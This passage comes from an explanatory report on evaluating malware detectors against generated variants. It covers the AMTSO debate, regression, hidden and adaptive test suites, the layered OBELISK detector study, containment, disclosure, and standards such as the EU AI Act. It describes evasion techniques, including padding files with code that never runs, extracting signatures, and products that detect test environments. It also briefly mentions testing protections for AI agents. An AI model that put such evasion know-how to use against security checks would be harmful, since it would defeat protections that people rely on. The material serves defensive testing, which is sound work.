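Opponents of creating samples argue that testers could use fresh real ones instead. They point out that researchers were already finding more than 45,000 unique samples a day in 2009. A retrospective test, with the product frozen at an earlier date, could use them. Supporters reply that nobody can freeze a product that consults its vendor's servers. Opponents also argue that if criminals are going to repack a sample, the tester can wait for them to do it, and if they are not, the test imitates nothing. The printed reply is only that making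 the sample is quicker than waiting.

A freshly collected packed file has no unpacked version to compare it with, so when a detector misses it, testers cannot tell whether the packer was responsible. Opponents' claim that fresh samples "would yield equivalent results" is therefore wrong if the aim is to find out whether packing causes the misses, though it is reasonable if the aim is to estimate how much current malware a product catches.

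Opponents have a stronger case when testers use packing to enlarge a collection. A tester who runs 1,000 samples through ten packers has 10,000 files, but in AMTSO's words "you only have the number of samples you started with". AMTSO is right about sample size, since variants of one seed are not independent evidence. The same passage calls the extra files "of little value" because they are functionally equivalent, but a variant test requires functional equivalence.

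Critics also object that vendors who receive thousands of artificial samples may fill their signature databases with files that no customer will encounter. More seriously, a sample or description of a successful new technique could help criminals. AMTSO's first principle is that testing must not endanger the public, and both sides of the debate agree that testers should never publish samples that use unknown techniques. A cautious tester can therefore use well-known transformations, choose seeds that don't spread, and keep the results inside the laboratory. The dispute hardly affects tests on harmless programs or on code with accidental flaws, because rewriting these creates no malware.

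### What AMTSO and the laboratories do now

AMTSO has not adopted either side's position as a rule. Its *Documents* page now lists the 2009 paper in an archive, and its *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2018) cites the paper only as an informative reference, which is explanatory and not binding. The standard governs how testers and vendors deal with each other, and AMTSO states that it does not assure the accuracy of results.

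The next version, AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019), requires testers to explain in advance where their samples come from and how they will check them. It advises them to use only samples they can give to vendors for validation, or for which they can supply enough evidence for vendors to confirm a miss and fix the product. Vendors may not alter a product during a test to influence the result. Laboratories now follow version 1.3, as AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) shows.

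To test protection against sophisticated attacks, AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing Protection Against Targeted Attacks* (2016) recommends using attacks designed for the test network and possibly for the product under test. Attackers prepare differently for different products, which is also the reason for using adaptive tests in general. A breach at a company using product X therefore does not show that product Y would have prevented it. AMTSO suggests grading products by the skill, time and resources needed to defeat them.

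AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) extends this to products that protect AI agents. The June draft, which preceded the version adopted in September, says that scenarios made by the tester can be useful if the report documents their origin. A scenario normally counts only if the harm occurs when the protection is switched off, and the tester should ideally confirm this before and after the test. If the agent's own model refuses to carry out the attack, the tester reports the refusal separately and gives the security product no credit for it.

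Commercial laboratories already build attacks to test security products. AV-Comparatives' *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2025 (Enterprise)* (2025) describes 15 attacks that the laboratory prepared with encoded or encrypted malicious code. The laboratory ran them by hand against six business products without telling the vendors the methods beforehand. An attack succeeded if it gave the attacker stable remote control of the machine. To earn a certificate, a product had to stop at least 8 of the 15 attacks without blocking legitimate activity. The six products stopped between 9 and 15.

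In this test, the laboratory did not compare each disguised attack with an undisguised version, so a miss doesn't show whether the disguise mattered. The number of attacks is also small. If they were a random sample of similar attacks, a product that stopped 13 of 15 would have a 95% Wilson interval of 62% to 96% for the share of such attacks it stops. AMTSO's *SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026) records an SE Labs test that combined targeted attacks using established techniques with threats live on the internet at the time.

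### A programme with three levels

No standard prescribes the programme below, and its numbers are examples. It divides the work by how much effort each test takes. Developers run a small test constantly, an evaluation team runs a larger one before each release, and outsiders search for weaknesses once a year.

| | Regression suite | Hidden suite | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any change to the model, its threshold or the software around it | Every planned release | Once a year and after any redesign |
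| Owner | Development team | Evaluation team that does not train the detector | Outside testers who report to the head of security |
| Pass condition | No confirmed new misses or false alarms | Every transformation family meets limits set in advance | Few enough seeds have an undetected valid variant within the agreed budget |
| Response to failure | Hold the change and find the cause | Delay the release or record a signed exception | Repair the detector and commission a new search |

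#### The regression suite

A regression suite checks that an update has not broken something that used to work. It might contain 100 malicious and 100 harmless seeds with five variants each, or 1,000 variants in total. A suite for a vulnerability detector should also include repaired functions, which the detector must not flag. The tester checks the variants for validity once and reuses them.

The triggers should include easily overlooked changes, such as a new unpacking tool or a revised instruction to a language model. A language model hosted by another company may change without the team doing anything, so a detector built on one also needs testing on a fixed schedule.

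The pass condition has to allow for chance. If a detector changes one verdict in 1,000 at random, a suite of 1,000 variants has a 63% chance of showing at least one change even if the update did nothing. The test software should therefore rerun each changed case several times, on both the old and new versions, before it blocks the update. If the change persists, the controls from the section on failed tests help the developers find the cause.

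Developers see this suite every day and will fit the detector to it, deliberately or not. A perfect result means only that the update broke none of these cases, so the company should not advertise it as a measure of robustness. A team that uses a vulnerability detector also should not treat a vanished alert as proof of a fix, because edits in the CodeQL study removed alerts without fixing the flaws.

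#### The hidden suite

The hidden suite estimates how well the detector handles variants that its developers have not seen. Suppose it contains 300 malicious seeds, each with one variant from each of ten families, and the company wants at least 90% detection in every family. If the detector missed 30 variants in a family, its measured rate would be exactly 90%, but this would be weak evidence that the true rate is at least 90%. For 95% confidence, the detector can miss only about 20 of the 300. The company also needs a limit on false alarms for harmless variants, measured at the detection threshold it will use in the released product.

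If a detector must pass every family, it will often fail by chance. A detector that truly catches 95% of variants in each family has about an 8% chance of missing more than 20 in a given family. If the ten results were independent, it would fail at least one family more than half the time. The evaluation team can reduce this problem by using more seeds, or by planning in advance to repeat any narrow failure on a second set of seeds. It should not wait for the results and then choose to repeat the ones it dislikes.

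When the detector fails, the evaluation team tells the developers which family caused the failure and gives them a few examples. The team then moves those examples from the hidden suite to the regression suite. If the company has to release the product anyway, a named manager should sign an exception that gives the reason, the temporary protection and a date for the repair.

#### The adaptive test

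Outside testers are less likely to share the developers' assumptions about what an attacker would try. Their contract should state how much they may learn about the detector, how many queries they may make, which transformations they may use and how they will confirm that a variant still works. A company might tolerate valid undetected variants for at most five of 50 seeds after 500 queries per seed.

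The company can grade by effort, as AMTSO suggests, by tracking how many queries or working days the testers need for each success. This is more useful than requiring the testers to find nothing, which rewards hiring weak testers. AMTSO warns that such a test can become a measure of the tester's skill. If testers need more effort than they did the year before, the evidence of improvement is better when the same search software, with the same settings, also took longer.

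After a repair, rerunning only the old successful variants would show little, since the developers may have trained the detector on them. The company needs to search for new variants, preferably with a different method. The old variants still belong in the regression suite, to check whether a later update undoes the repair.

### The model alone and the whole product

Users rely on the whole product, not only its model. In May 2010, AMTSO adopted guidelines for testing whole products, which Prince (2010), in *AV Testing Body Approves New Guidelines for Anti-Malware Products*, described as a call for a more balanced look at the products' effectiveness. Testing one layer can mislead in either direction, because another layer may catch what the model misses, or the way the layers pass files to each other may open a gap that no single layer has.

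Ponte and colleagues measured both effects in September 2026 on OBELISK, a detector for Windows malware that they built from public parts. Its first layer has 236 signatures and a list of known harmless files. The second is a static model made of decision trees, and the third is a neural network that reads a record of the program's behaviour in an emulator. They made variants of 700 malicious files by adding content that never runs, using either OBELISK's own first two layers or a stand-in to guide the changes. They then submitted the finished variants to the whole system and counted a file as missed if at least one of its variants went undetected.

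In the standard configuration, the signatures alone stopped about 75% of the attacks when the researchers prepared the variants without knowing the signatures, and about 25% when they knew the signatures and avoided triggering them. Testing only the static model would therefore have left out the layer that stopped most of the attacks prepared without that knowledge. But testing the whole product without knowing the signatures would have overstated the protection left after the signatures leaked. Vendors often store signatures on customers' machines, where an attacker can extract them.

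The 75% may overstate the result, because the signature layer may sometimes have reacted to the added content rather than to the malware. Some of that content came from harmless programs and could itself trigger a signature. Adding the same content to harmless seeds would show how often this happens.

The study also found a weakness in the rule that connects the layers. The configuration that was fastest to train also had the loosest rule for letting the static model clear low-scoring files without emulation. On ordinary files it caught about 96% of malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%, nearly matching the best configuration, but under attack it was among the least robust. Many variants only had to get past the static model, and the behaviour model, trained on 3,373 records instead of 67,611, stopped almost none of those that reached it. The standard configuration was generally the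 most robust, but it took at least four seconds per file on average, about ten times as long as the others.

These results are more reliable for comparing configurations than for estimating how robust any of them is. The researchers did not try to mislead the behaviour model, and they did not search against the complete system, because each query could take several seconds of emulation. They therefore describe their robustness figures as an upper limit. OBELISK is a research system, and commercial products may connect their layers differently.

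The regression suite can test the model alone, which is fast and shows developers where a change in the score came from. The hidden suite should test the complete product as customers receive it and record which layer decided each case. In its 2026 draft, AMTSO likewise credits a product for stopping an attack at any stage, and asks testers to state whether a result concerns one stage or the whole chain.

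Unlike an isolated model, a whole product can change in response to the test. If it sends a suspicious variant to its vendor during the first scan, it may recognise that variant on the second scan as a result. The tester should therefore use the first verdict on each variant as the main result, report later verdicts separately, and test all products at about the same time.

### Containment, access and disclosure

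Testing malicious variants requires isolated machines, encrypted storage, a record of who has used each file, and a way to restore the machines after every run. The suite should exclude seeds that copy themselves to other computers unless spreading is the behaviour under test. Fake services can replace the internet, as in sandbox tests, and AMTSO's draft for AI agents also recommends using invented records and credentials instead of real ones.

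Products that need an internet connection to work cannot be completely isolated during testing. If such a product uploads suspicious files, its vendor may receive part of the hidden suite during the first test. The 2019 standard allows a tester to ask vendors what kinds of data their products send to the cloud. The tester should get this information before using a hidden suite on a connected product, and should treat every uploaded variant as disclosed.

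The people who generate the variants, check their validity and run the tests need access to them. Detector developers need the regression suite but not the hidden suite. Outside researchers may need files to confirm a published result, and the tester can give them access inside the laboratory or under an agreement. A public report can name the classes of transformation, illustrate them with harmless code, and give the numbers of seeds, variants and validity failures. Readers can judge the test design from these details without receiving working malware.

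Vendors need more evidence than the public does so they can repair their products and dispute mistakes. The tester should give every vendor its evidence at the same time, after the test. AMTSO calls it unfair to show samples to some vendors in advance but not to others, and requires testers to keep the available logs until all disputes are over. In its 2026 draft, AMTSO asks testers who find a new way to bypass a product to allow time for repair before publication, or to remove the dangerous details.

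A tester can answer the old complaint about swollen signature databases by sending the vendor a description of the transformation and a few examples instead of thousands of files. The vendor can then fix the general weakness. To check the fix, the tester should make new variants with the same transformation, because the detector would also catch the original examples if the vendor had only added a signature for each one.

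### Suite rotation and cost

Because developers can fit a detector to variants they know, a hidden suite has to change over time. The tester can replace a quarter of the seeds each year and hold back one or two transformation families for later suites. The tester should remove a variant early if a developer has seen it, a product has uploaded it, or it no longer works after an operating system change.

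Replacing variants makes scores from different years hard to compare, so the tester should run the old detector on both suites. Suppose it detects 90% of variants in the old suite and 84% in the new one, while its successor detects 88% in the new one. The successor is better by four percentage points on the new suite. Its score is lower than the old detector's 90% only because the new suite is harder.

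Some products may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. The 2019 standard requires vendors that formally take part in a test to disclose any feature designed to prevent accurate testing, such as one that reacts to file or folder names used by testers. Such features become less useful if testers change those names and the layout of the test machines along with the variants. AV-Comparatives says it would take countermeasures if it saw a product adapting to its test environment.

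The computing time for variant tests depends mainly on how long each run takes. In the OBELISK study, extracting static features took about 0.26 seconds per file and emulation about 8.1 seconds. At those speeds, one machine could process the 3,000 malicious variants of the hidden suite in about 13 minutes with static analysis, or in just under seven hours if every file also needed emulation. An adaptive search with 500 queries for each of 700 seeds would need 350,000 runs. With emulation at every query, that would take about 33 days on one machine, which explains why the researchers did not attempt it.

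Validity checks can take longer than running the detector. Running 3,000 variants five times for two minutes each takes 500 machine-hours, though the tester can spread this over many machines and has to do it only once per suite. Adding reviewers is harder than adding machines, and auditing 200 doubtful variants at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours. A small team should therefore use fewer variants per seed before it gives up the checks, since extra variants of the same seed add little precision.

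### Competitions, standards and law

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, which began in 2019, has been the closest thing to a public adaptive test. Contestants received 50 malicious Windows files and tried to change them so that three published models would not detect them. A sandbox checked that the changed files still behaved as before. In 2020, the organisers added a track in which contestants could submit detectors for others to attack. Such contests reveal weaknesses that a company's own testers may not think of, but entry is voluntary. The number of successful contestants also depends on who takes part and how much time they spend.

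Hand-written detection rules can be scored without any variants. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, part of the US research organisation MITRE, first released a method for this in 2023 and describes it in *Summiting the Pyramid* (2024). An analyst examines what a rule depends on and judges how hard that would be for an attacker to avoid. The method has five levels. In *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0*, rules at level 3 depend on features of existing tools, those at level 4 on behaviour common to some ways of carrying out a technique, and those at level 5 on behaviour at the core of the technique, which the centre describes as unavoidable in any implementation. The method also has three columns that record where the signal comes from, because an attacker can interfere with some sources of data more easily than others.

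The score is a prediction that a variant test can check. If a rule at level 5 misses a valid variant that still uses the technique, either the analyst has overrated the rule or the data source failed to record the behaviour. Public collections already use the method. For example, the repository of rules in Sigma, a common format for detection rules, has a label for the score. The method suits rules whose conditions an analyst can read, but it is hard to apply to a neural network that learned its own features.

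NIST, the US standards institute, published the current edition of its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning in 2025. The taxonomy defines evasion, in which an attacker changes an input to get a wrong answer from a trained model, and distinguishes it from attacks such as poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data. A tester can use these terms to state what an adaptive test covers. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance and does not set a test procedure or a pass mark. It concerns machine learning, so it has little relevance to products that rely only on signatures or hand-written rules.

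The ISO/IEC 24029 series of international standards covers the robustness of neural networks. The first part, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods of assessing it. The second, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which try to prove that a network's output stays within bounds over a defined range of inputs. Variant tests fit among the empirical methods, but the series does not require them. It also does not cover decision trees, signatures or rules, so it does not apply to two of OBELISK's three layers.

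The only binding rule in this group is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act. It requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their lifetime. Where appropriate, their security must include measures against inputs designed to make the model err. A variant test could help show that a provider has met this duty, but the article does not mention such tests or set a minimum score.

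Most security detectors fall outside Article 15 because they are not high-risk systems under the Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but its recitals exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity. An ordinary virus scanner or phishing filter is therefore not covered, even at a power company. But if a high-risk system, such as one for ranking job applicants, has a built-in filter to screen incoming documents, the provider has to consider the filter when showing that the whole system is robust.

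Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 15 was to apply from 2 August 2026 to the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already subject to EU safety law. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Providers should check which dates are in force in the consolidated text of the Act before planning a test around them.
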